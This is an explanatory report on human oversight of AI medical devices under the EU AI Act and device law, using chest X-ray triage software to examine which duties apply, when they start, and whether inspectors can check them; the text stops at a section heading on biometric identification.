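# Human oversight of high-risk AI in medical devices: what regulations require and whether it can be checked

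## What human oversight of a medical AI device involves

Human oversight of a medical AI device is the work people do to keep the device's mistakes from affecting patients. They compare its output with other evidence, correct or reject the output when it is wrong, and take the device out of use if it fails too often. Most such devices are software that takes in an X-ray, a scan, a tissue slide or a set of laboratory values and gives a clinician a warning, an outlined area, a probable diagnosis or a draft report to act on.

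The usual arrangement is called "human in the loop". In radiology, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, this mostly means that radiologists review and edit the software's output before it enters the patient's record. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and most medical AI that needs outside certification counts as high-risk. The older Medical Device Regulation (MDR) contains no specific oversight duty, as *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* points out, although its requirement for safety mechanisms could imply a power to override.

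Human oversight of a medical AI device requires someone to look at a particular output at a particular moment, with a real chance of noticing if it is wrong. A hospital setting up oversight, or an inspector judging it, needs a description at this level of detail.

### A chest X-ray that the software marks as normal

Suppose a family doctor sends a patient with a cough for a chest X-ray. A radiographer takes the image, and within minutes AI software scores it for signs of disease. If the scores are below a set threshold, the software marks the image as normal.

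What happens after the software marks a chest X-ray normal depends on the clinic. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, describe a public clinic in Singapore where the treating doctor could look at such an X-ray straight away and send the patient home. A radiologist still reported every X-ray, by the following day if the software had marked it normal. A vetting doctor then reviewed those later reports, and the clinic could call the patient back. A treating doctor who was unsure could ask for the radiologist's report sooner.

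This gives several people a chance to catch a mistake, but their chances are far from equal. The radiographer can notice a blurred or badly framed image, for which the software's mark means little. The treating doctor knows the patient but has less training in reading films, and sees the mark along with the image. The radiologist is the best at reading films but has usually never met the patient. The vetting doctor can spot a conflict between the radiologist's report and the decision to send the patient home, but only a day later.

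Correctly marking an X-ray as normal can still lead to a wrong decision. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though the X-ray is normal. The paper also notes that radiology has no agreed definition of a normal X-ray. One that is considered normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young patient, so a reviewer has to know how the manufacturer defined "normal".

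The Singapore team had tested its software beforehand and found a negative predictive value of 91.3%, which means that about 9 in every 100 films marked normal contained some abnormality. Many abnormalities make no difference to treatment, however. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) looked for those that do. They ran a different product for a year at five UK hospital sites without letting it affect the reporting. It marked 12,422 of 63,083 films as normal, and experts who reviewed the disagreements between software and radiologists found 31 clinically significant misses. The paper gives this as 0.05% of all films. Among the films marked normal, the rate is about one in 400, which is the more useful figure for someone whose job is to check those films. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since a lesion that both the software and the radiologist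 overlooked would not show up as a disagreement.

Most of the 31 misses involved subtle or overlapping lesions, so the reviewer has to find something that is hard to see and turns up once in several hundred films.

### Who controls what

The people who examine the film work mostly under conditions set by others. The AI Act calls whoever develops a system and markets it under their own name the *provider*. For a medical device this is normally the manufacturer, and guidance from MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group of national device authorities, treats the two terms as equivalent. The provider chooses the data used to train the software, what counts as "normal", the screen layout and the warnings in the instructions.

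The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, usually the hospital. It decides who reads the films, how many they read in a session, whether they have the patient's earlier images available, and whether the treating doctor sees the software's mark before the radiologist has reported. Sometimes it also helps choose the technical settings. The Singapore team lowered the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 so that the software would label fewer diseased films as normal, although this meant more false alarms.

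The *reviewer* is the clinician who checks the output in a given case. The AI Act has no such term. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that the Act does not regulate clinicians directly and involves them only as the competent people to whom hospitals assign oversight. In their view, this leaves clinicians accountable for the outcome without matching control over what produced it. Nash and colleagues note that manufacturers' instructions for radiology AI also typically make the health professional responsible for every resulting decision.

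Sources differ on where to draw the line between deployer and reviewer. *Guiding AI in radiology*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, counts any radiologist who uses AI in the clinic as a deployer, with a deployer's legal duties. That reading fits a radiologist who runs a private practice and buys the software, but it fits an employed radiologist poorly, because the employee uses the system under the hospital's authority. MDCG also warns against equating the Act's "deployer" with the "user" of device law, who is the person handling the device. An inspector has to know who the deployer is to know whose records to ask for.

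Two outside bodies are also involved. A *notified body* is an independent organisation that assesses a device before the manufacturer may sell it in the EU. According to *Medicine, healthcare and the AI act*, its work under the MDR centres on the clinical evaluation, risk management and the plan for surveillance after sale. A *market surveillance authority* is the public body that enforces the rules for products already on the market. These authorities get much of their information from manufacturers. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must report serious incidents and investigate them in coordination with the national authorities. But manufacturers can only report incidents that somebody has noticed. If a reviewer passes a film that shows an early tumour, the diagnosis may come a year later without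 anyone connecting it with the software.

### What the reviewer has to check

Medical AI devices do different jobs, and the job determines what there is to check. US device law defines three of these jobs with unusual precision.

Some software only sorts a worklist. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device register, *Product Classification*, describes programs that move urgent images up the queue and give no other information from their analysis. The reviewer has to read the whole image as if the software did not exist. The risk is that the reviewer takes an unflagged image for a healthy one. One product of this type for chest X-rays looks only for fluid around the lung and air that has leaked into the space around it, according to its FDA summary, which Innolitics reproduces in its database. The software could therefore work as intended and still leave an X-ray with an obvious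 tumour unflagged.

Other software *marks a finding*. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) describes it as directing the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. It often does this with a coloured heat map. The reviewer has to judge whether the marked spot is a real abnormality and also search the rest of the image. The Singapore doctors found the heat map helpful when it highlighted one area, but one of them could not reach a decision when it highlighted much of the lung.

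Software that *proposes a diagnosis* also characterises what it finds, such as by labelling it suspicious for cancer. The American rule for such programs, in the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to the clinician. The reviewer therefore has to weigh the proposal against the image and everything the software did not have, such as the patient's history or last year's film. A "normal" mark is also a proposed diagnosis, namely that there is nothing to find.

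Finally, some devices *act without a reader*. In *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?*, the Lithuanian company Oxipit describes a product that writes the final report on chest X-rays it scores as normal with high confidence, and leaves all others to a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* covers a similar device for breast screening. (The CE mark shows that a product meets EU requirements.) No reviewer sees the individual cases that these devices clear, so people can only oversee how the devices perform across many cases. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the films that the software has passed, because the usual audits compare one reader's report with another's, and these films have no human report to compare. Oxipit's plan involves people earlier. The software first runs on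 old images, then writes preliminary reports under supervision, and only then reports alone.

A single product can do several of these jobs. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a marketplace listing, describes software that signs off normal films by itself, prioritises the rest and labels up to 75 kinds of finding on them. One therefore has to assess whether oversight is adequate for each function, rather than for the product as a whole.

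### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. They later found it in medicine, where an experiment with 27 mammogram readers suggested that experience reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* attributes two kinds of error to misuse of automation and overreliance on it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An X-ray marked normal doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the mark is advice to do nothing. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, uses the term "AI omission trust" for treating a missing alert or a low risk score as positive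 reassurance. One of the Singapore doctors described this kind of "mental reassurance" after a briefing on the software's high sensitivity.

A doctor who nearly always agrees with a device is not necessarily biased. If the device is right 399 times in 400, agreeing that often is sensible, and a reviewer who examined every film carefully would show the same pattern. Whether the reviewer is biased depends on how they reached the agreement. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* also suggests that long runs of normal films may by themselves make radiologists more likely to miss an abnormality. An inspector who finds a missed tumour therefore cannot assume that the software's influence caused the error.

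### Presence, capability and performance

Similarly worded rules on oversight can require quite different things, as three invented rules for the X-ray show.

A process meets a *presence requirement* if it includes a person, whatever that person does. An example is "A radiologist must sign the report of every chest X-ray that the software marks as normal."

A *capability requirement* is met when the person has what they need to review and override the device's output. An example is "The hospital must give the radiologist the full image, the patient's earlier films, training in what the software tends to miss, enough time for each film, and authority to reject the software's mark."

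A *performance requirement* can be met only by showing that human review works. For example, a rule might read: "Each year the hospital must mix test films with known answers among the ordinary ones. Its radiologists must catch at least 90% of the wrong 'normal' marks and reject no more than 5% of the correct ones. The hospital must send the results to the health inspectorate."

The limit on wrong rejections is needed because a radiologist who rejected every mark would catch all the errors but save no work.

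Much of the ethical writing on oversight argues for requiring more than a human's presence. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) holds that meaningful oversight takes real competence and independent judgement, which merely having a human formally in the loop does not provide. This is surely right, but it mostly supports capability requirements, which have their own limits. Omeljančiuk and colleagues point out that overriding a device takes time and further tests, even when a clinician has every technical means of doing it. A well-equipped radiologist can also click "approve" without reviewing the case. Only the performance rule would reveal that, and it is the most expensive of the three because someone has to assemble the test films and establish the right answers.

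### Whether anyone can check the duty

A sensible duty can still be impossible to check. To judge whether a duty can be checked, it helps to ask whether it says who must do what, what record compliance leaves, what result counts as enough, and who inspects compliance. The table applies these questions to the three invented rules.

| | Presence rule | Capability rule | Performance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
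| Who must do what? | The radiologist signs | The hospital supplies images, training, time and authority | The hospital runs the test; radiologists catch the errors |
| What record remains? | A name and a time on the report | Rosters, training files, system settings | Test results |
| What counts as enough? | A signature, whatever came before it | Clear for the images, open for "enough time" | 90 in 100 errors caught, at most 5 in 100 correct marks rejected |
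| Who inspects it? | The rule names nobody | The rule names nobody | The health inspectorate |

The signature does well on the first two questions because it identifies one person and one act, and leaves a dated record that is easy to find years later. If the rule is meant only to establish who is responsible for the report, the signature does well on the third question too, because a signed report fulfils that purpose.

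A radiologist's signature on a report does not show that they examined the film. A radiologist who studies the image for two minutes and compares it with last year's leaves the same record as one who sees the word "normal" and signs. An inspector cannot tell from that record whether any examination took place, or how much would have been enough. Checking whether the reports were correct helps less than one might expect, because significant misses are rare. At the rate that Storey and colleagues found, an inspector who pulled 400 signed reports on films the software had marked normal would expect to find about one in which it had missed something significant. In all the others, a careful and a careless radiologist would have signed the same correct report. The missed finding would probably be a subtle lesion, which a careful radiologist might also have missed.

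Better records would make human oversight easier to check. Many systems for documenting oversight mainly record disagreement. In the prostate-scan case in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, for example, users write down their reason when they send a doubtful case to a radiologist. They leave no such record when they accept the software's result, which is where automation bias would occur. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, then the software's result, then the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often the software turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. For the chest X-ray, the radiologist would record a reading before seeing the software's mark. An inspector could learn far more from such a record than from a signature, but would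 still need the rule, or somebody with authority under it, to set how many changes from right to wrong are too many.

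## Which European rules apply to a medical AI device, and from when

Whether European law requires effective oversight of a medical AI device depends mostly on whether a notified body must assess the device before sale. The AI Act relies on the device classes in the MDR and the IVDR rather than its own list of risky medical devices, so a product's class also determines whether the hospital using it has oversight duties under the Act.

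### From product to high-risk system

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or monitoring a disease (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). This includes software that looks for tumours on chest X-rays, but not software that books appointments. The MDR covers most devices, and the IVDR covers those that examine samples from the body, such as blood or tissue.

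The device must also be, or contain, an AI system. The Act's definition, quoted in joint guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board (MDCG 2025-6), covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Such a system may adapt after deployment but need not, so a neural network that the manufacturer freezes before sale still counts. Older techniques such as expert systems can also count, since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists them alongside machine learning as AI technologies.

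The remaining factor is the device's class. From lowest to highest risk, the classes are I, IIa, IIb and III under the MDR and A, B, C and D under the IVDR. The table is based on the one in MDCG 2025-6.

| Device | Needs a notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
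| MDR class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile, and classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Device that a health institution makes and uses only in-house | No | No |

To be high-risk under Article 6(1), the AI must also be either the device itself, as diagnostic software is, or a "safety component" of it. New paragraphs in Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or service efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a CT scanner, a program that organizes the operator's menu would probably not be high-risk, but one that sets the radiation dose would be.

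### The same X-ray software, bought and home-made

The chest X-ray software counts as high-risk. The MDR puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, with narrow exceptions, so a notified body has to assess it, and that requirement makes it high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The same is true of most medical AI, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group.

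A university hospital might instead train its own program to do the same job and use it only on its own patients. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets health institutions make devices for their own use without a notified body, on certain conditions. The program is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, and neither Article 14 (designing a system so that people can oversee it) nor Article 26 (the deployer's duties) applies to it, although a missed tumour is just as dangerous to the patient. The guidance acknowledges that in-house AI carries inherent risks and says that further advice will follow. The general safety requirements of device law still apply, as do the AI Act's prohibitions. A hospital also cannot avoid the Act just by copying a commercial product, because it must justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs.

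An inspector who finds AI in a reading room therefore needs to ask who made it before asking how anyone oversees it.

An AI system can also be classified as high-risk through Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses of AI, including emergency patient triage. A triage program that is also a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body could qualify under both routes. In that case, according to MDCG 2025-6, the route through device law should prevail.

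### One assessment, sometimes by sample

A manufacturer follows the MDR or IVDR procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements, including design for human oversight, in the same assessment. The manufacturer can also keep a single set of technical documentation for both.

However, for class IIa and IIb devices, device law lets the notified body review the files for a sample of products rather than every one. The Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that the same sampling rules apply to high-risk AI. Before issuing a certificate, the body has to examine at least one representative device in each category for class IIa, and one in each narrower "generic device group" for class IIb. A company with several class IIa imaging products in one category could therefore get its certificate even though nobody outside the company had read how a clinician is supposed to override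 one of them.

Notified bodies also need authority to assess AI. Under the European Union's amending regulation, bodies that already certify medical devices may, subject to conditions, assess them against the AI Act for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so bodies that want to continue this work will also need a designation under the AI Act. The regulation provides for a single application to make that easier. According to the Commission's proposal, a shortage of notified bodies created bottlenecks when the MDR and IVDR took effect. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR.

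### When the duties start

The high-risk duties for medical devices apply to both manufacturers and hospitals from 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, which MDCG 2025-6 still gives. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the block of rules containing Articles 14 and 26 because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
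| 2 February 2025 | The duty concerning staff's AI literacy starts |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force and softens that duty |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's acts under Article 2(13) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |
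| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

For the triage program, the start date is December 2027 or August 2028, depending on which of the two routes applies. The amending regulation confirms that such a product follows the device-law assessment procedure, but it sets no separate date for products that qualify under both routes. If device law prevails, as MDCG 2025-6 states, the date is August 2028, though a cautious manufacturer might still prepare for December 2027.

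In December 2026, a hospital that uses AI on its X-rays has no duty under Article 26 to organise their review. It must support the AI literacy of the staff who use the software, but it has been explicit in the law since July 2026 that the hospital need not guarantee any individual a particular level. The MDR and national rules on professional care apply throughout.

### Devices already on the market

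Many devices will remain outside the high-risk duties even after August 2028. Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the market before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

How much this exempts depends on what "on the market" refers to. The Medical Device Coordination Group took it to mean each individual product, so a copy sold after the start date would have had to comply even if the same model had been on sale for years. Under the recitals of the European Union's 2026 regulation, however, a manufacturer that lawfully sold one unit before the date can go on selling the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design stays the same.

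The exemption covers "operators", which in the AI Act include deployers, so a hospital could apparently buy an exempt model in 2030 and have no Article 26 duties for it. If one hospital uses an X-ray product first sold in June 2028 and another uses one first sold that October, only the second would have to organise oversight under the Act. To know which duties apply, an inspector needs the date the manufacturer first sold the model and a history of its design changes.

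This arrangement gives manufacturers a reason to bring products to market before August 2028 and to change them as little as possible afterwards. Imaging software rarely stays the same for long, because hospitals replace scanners and manufacturers retrain their models, so products may gradually lose the exemption. How quickly this happens depends on which changes count as significant, and the amending regulation gives no threshold.

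Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. Article 111 does not define "public authority", so it is uncertain whether a publicly owned hospital counts as one.

### Where device law may stand in for the AI Act

To reduce duplication, the amending regulation added Article 2(13) to the AI Act. It allows the Commission to limit a duty under the Act where the law for that kind of product already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, provided that overall protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which systems and duties this affects, under what conditions, and how far the duties are limited.

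The Commission has to do so by delegated act, which is binding legislation it adopts under powers from an existing law. The published law requires delegated acts, although press accounts of the May 2026 political deal mentioned implementing acts. Parliament or the Council of member states' governments can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day might therefore take effect only in February 2028, which would leave manufacturers six months to adjust.

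The Commission can limit only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Article 14 is in that range and Article 26 is not.

Limiting Article 14 for medical devices would be hard to justify, because the test is equivalent protection and the MDR has no specific oversight duty. A manufacturer could cite MDCG 2025-6, which accepts that human oversight can be one of the risk-control measures device law requires (safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then safety information). But a notified body has no specific oversight feature to look for under a general duty to reduce risk. If the Commission did limit Article 14, hospitals would keep their duties under Article 26, while manufacturers would have less obligation to build devices that people can oversee. The requirements on risk management and quality management are more likely to be limited, since device law already regulates both in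 detail.

### The proposal to take devices out of the Act's direct reach

A separate proposal, COM(2025) 1023, would go much further. One provision would move both the MDR and the IVDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The Commission published the proposal on 16 December 2025 to simplify the two regulations, after an evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026), written for Parliament's research service.

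Both sections are lists of product laws. For a product under Section A, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply alongside the product law. For a product under Section B, the only parts of the Act that apply directly are the classification rule in Article 6(1), an article on real-world testing, and some closing articles that mostly amend other laws. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly. Medical Device Network describes the move as removing devices from the Act's high-risk scope, but they would technically remain high-risk, with almost no duties attached to that classification.

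Parliament had already tried to do this in the proposal that became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Its amendments of 26 March 2026 would have moved all the Section A laws to Section B, as IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* reports. The final text moved only the machinery law.

The arrangement for machinery could be a model for medical devices. The Commission must add the AI Act's design requirements to machinery law, along with the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028 to avoid a gap in the rules. They include the substance of Article 14 but not of Article 26. If medical devices were treated the same way, manufacturers would still have to design for oversight, but hospitals would lose their duty under the AI Act to organise it.

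Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the device reform on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, which draws on the committee's press release, members want to remove duplicate requirements in the AI Act and the MDR, and want the Commission to propose AI rules tailored to medical devices by delegated act. They also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

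That last point could fill the gap in the machinery model, depending on how legislators write it. They might create a legal duty like those in Article 26, or only require each hospital to keep a written policy.

The full Parliament expects to vote in its session of 14 to 17 December 2026 and would then negotiate with the Council. Unless those negotiations produce a new law, devices stay in Section A and the August 2028 date still applies.

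### One set of rules or two

The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) supports the overall direction of the reform but asks for targeted changes, and it sets out its case on AI in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. The AI requirements would go into Annex I of the MDR and IVDR, which already contains the general safety requirements for devices, and notified bodies would assess them in their full clinical context.

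This argument is good when applied to Article 14. Whether a radiologist can realistically override software depends on how a reading room works, and a body that already examines the clinical evidence is well placed to judge that. The argument is weaker for Article 26. MedTech Europe wants the new rules to reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 26, but Annex I sets requirements for products, and notified bodies do not certify hospitals.

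Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposes the move to Section B, arguing that devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful obligations and that patients' protection would depend on future delegated acts and standards with no guaranteed timing or scope. MedTech Europe accepts that concern about the transition is legitimate. A fixed deadline like the one for machinery would address the timing, but the Commission would still have to decide much of the content. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, also opposes an exit from the AI Act. MedTech Europe and the TÜV-Verband both have a commercial interest, since device manufacturers pay for the assessments and several TÜV companies are notified bodies.

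### Other changes that would shift the boundary

The device reform could also take some products out of the high-risk category by rewriting the MDR's classification rule for software. Ordinary class I software needs no notified body, so it is not high-risk under Article 6(1), whichever section of Annex I the MDR is in. Legal commentators disagree about how the new rule would affect access to class I. Mondaq's *EU Commission Proposes Much Anticipated MDR And IVDR Revision* expects that significantly more software could fall into that class. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision* finds that neither the Commission's wording nor the July 2026 draft by Oliver Schenk, the member of Parliament in charge of the file, would make it much easier for software to qualify. The second article covers more of the legislative history, but the final wording is still open.

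The proposal would also loosen the conditions for in-house devices. According to Mondaq's summary of the Commission's text, a hospital making its own in vitro test would no longer have to show that there is no equivalent on the market, and hospitals could pass in-house devices on to other institutions in justified cases. A hospital that built a program for reading tissue slides could then share it with other hospitals without a notified body having examined how people are meant to oversee it.

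## What the European duties say, clause by clause

For medical AI that counts as high-risk, the AI Act requires the manufacturer to build a device that people can oversee, and the hospital to appoint suitable people to oversee it. No clause that applies to medical devices directly requires anyone to examine a particular output. This conclusion depends on the exact verbs the Act uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the text as it has stood since July 2026. For medical devices, Articles 12 to 14 and 26 start to apply in August 2028, and the Commission may still limit the manufacturer's duties under them.

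### Article 14: a device that people can oversee

Under Article 14(1), a high-risk system, including its interface, must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for this. The company that sells the chest X-ray software must therefore give the radiologist a way to see the film behind a "normal" mark and a way to reject the mark. If the radiologist has both but signs without looking at the film, neither the company nor the radiologist has broken Article 14, because the article requires the provider to make oversight possible but doesn't require the radiologist to carry it out.

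The purpose of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, and the intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the instructions. If the instructions tell the radiologist to read the whole film, then signing based on the mark alone is arguably misuse of this kind, and it is easy to foresee. A manufacturer accused of poor design could not then defend itself just by pointing out that the radiologist ignored the manual.

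Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) point out that the provisional text of early 2024 does not explain words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate". They add that the demands should generally be high because the article covers only high-risk systems.

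*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes prostate-scan software that rules out clear non-cancers without a radiologist, and argues that expert review of every such case would defeat the purpose of the product. Radiologists could instead review a fixed proportion of these cases, chosen at random. The Act doesn't specify a proportion, so one manufacturer might recommend 1% and another 20%. An inspector could ask either manufacturer for its reasoning, but could not cite a required minimum that it had failed to meet.

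Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable the reviewer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Point | What the reviewer must be able to do | With the chest X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it tends to miss subtle or overlapping lesions, and notice if it starts marking far more films as normal |
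| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Keep in mind, after 300 correct marks, that the next may be wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that "normal" means scores below a threshold, which a patient with early disease can also have |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the mark and report a nodule |
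| (e) | Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Switch the marking off, so that every film goes to ordinary reading |

An inspector can check point (d) at the screen by rejecting a mark, and point (e) by switching the software off. But Griesel and Matschak note that simply switching off software that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could be fatal. The final text therefore requires a halt "in a safe state".

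Points (a) to (c) concern what the reviewer understands, which nobody can establish by examining the product alone. The requirement became somewhat weaker during drafting. The Commission first proposed that overseers should fully understand the system's capacities and limits, Parliament preferred a sufficient understanding, and the final text requires a proper understanding of the relevant ones.

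Article 14 is clear about who must act. The provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. A notified body checks the documentation before sale, though perhaps only for a sample of products, and an authority can later require the provider to demonstrate conformity. What counts as enough to conform remains open. All this evidence is about the product, so it will look the same whether a hospital's radiologists catch most of the software's errors or none of them.

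### Articles 13 and 12: instructions and logs

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks, and the oversight measures chosen under Article 14. Where applicable, they must also explain how to interpret the output. An inspector can check most of this by reading the document.

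These instructions carry more weight than an ordinary manual because Article 26(1) obliges the hospital to take measures to ensure that it follows them. If the instructions require the radiologist to record a reading of the film before the software reveals its mark, a hospital that skips this step breaches the AI Act, even though the Act doesn't mention it. The manufacturer can thus turn a general duty to organise oversight into a specific one that an inspector can check.

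Providers may not do so, because an instruction like this slows down the customer's work and makes the product harder to sell, and Article 13 does not define how specific the measures must be. The usual sentence making the health professional responsible for every decision should not be enough on its own, because it assigns blame without describing any measure.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, where those events help to identify risks and substantial modifications, or to monitor the product after sale and its operation in the hospital. These purposes all concern how the system functions, so a log of the time, the image, the software version and the score could plausibly satisfy the article. Such a log would not show whether the radiologist opened the image, or for how long. The hospital's image archive might contain that information,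 but it might not be recorded anywhere.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* recommends much fuller logs that would record users' actions, overrides and clinicians' notes alongside the software's decisions and confidence scores, so that someone could later reconstruct how the department handled a case. A manufacturer could hardly monitor its product well after sale without some of this information, but Article 12 does not list it, so a provider who leaves it out has an arguable defence.

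The provider and the hospital must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. For software that looks for cancer, an appropriate period should run to years. A tumour that the software and the radiologist both missed may be found a year later, and a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence by then. But a hospital that disagrees could cite the six-month minimum to justify a shorter period.

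### Article 26: the people the hospital appoints

Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is the clearest capability requirement in the Act. An inspector can ask for the names, the training records and the written policy that lets a radiologist reject the software's marks.

However, the paragraph only requires a hospital to "assign" oversight. A hospital that appoints well-trained radiologists and supports them properly has complied, even if one of them then approves films without reading them. The paragraph also does not define "necessary" or mention time, although a radiologist with twenty seconds per film hardly has the necessary support. Griesel and Matschak add that the text does not settle how many qualified people a hospital needs, or whether it may give the task to a third party. The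 second question matters to any hospital that sends its films to an outside reading service at night.

Under Article 26(5), the hospital must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. These duties produce dated notices, so they are easier to check than most. But the monitoring duty covers the software. A department could track the software's scores every week, notice at once when a new scanner disrupts them, and never check how often its own radiologists catch a wrong mark.

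The authority that supervises medical devices under the MDR also supervises them under the AI Act, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*. Hospitals must cooperate with the authority, but Article 26 does not set a schedule for visits.

Inspectors will often lack one useful document, the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires for some systems. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must complete it before using many of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and it must describe how they will implement human oversight. The duty covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), so a public hospital does not need an assessment for X-ray software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

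### Article 4: AI literacy without a guaranteed level

Article 4 covers AI systems of every risk level, including the class I and home-made devices that Articles 14 and 26 do not cover. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's copy marks that sentence as deleted. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

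Under the old wording, an inspector could at least ask whether a radiologist knew enough, although the Act never defined how much was enough. Under the new wording, a hospital that offers a suitable course and keeps the attendance list has probably complied. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Inspectors may be able to compare a course with these.

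The literacy duty has become weaker at each stage. According to Griesel and Matschak, Parliament wanted providers to ensure that overseers were aware of automation bias and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes). The negotiators instead kept a modified version in the general article on literacy, which the 2026 amendment has softened.

Once Article 26(2) applies, the people who oversee a high-risk device must have the necessary competence and training. The amendment does not lower that standard, so a hospital cannot cite Article 4 to excuse an untrained overseer.

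### The stricter rule for biometric identification

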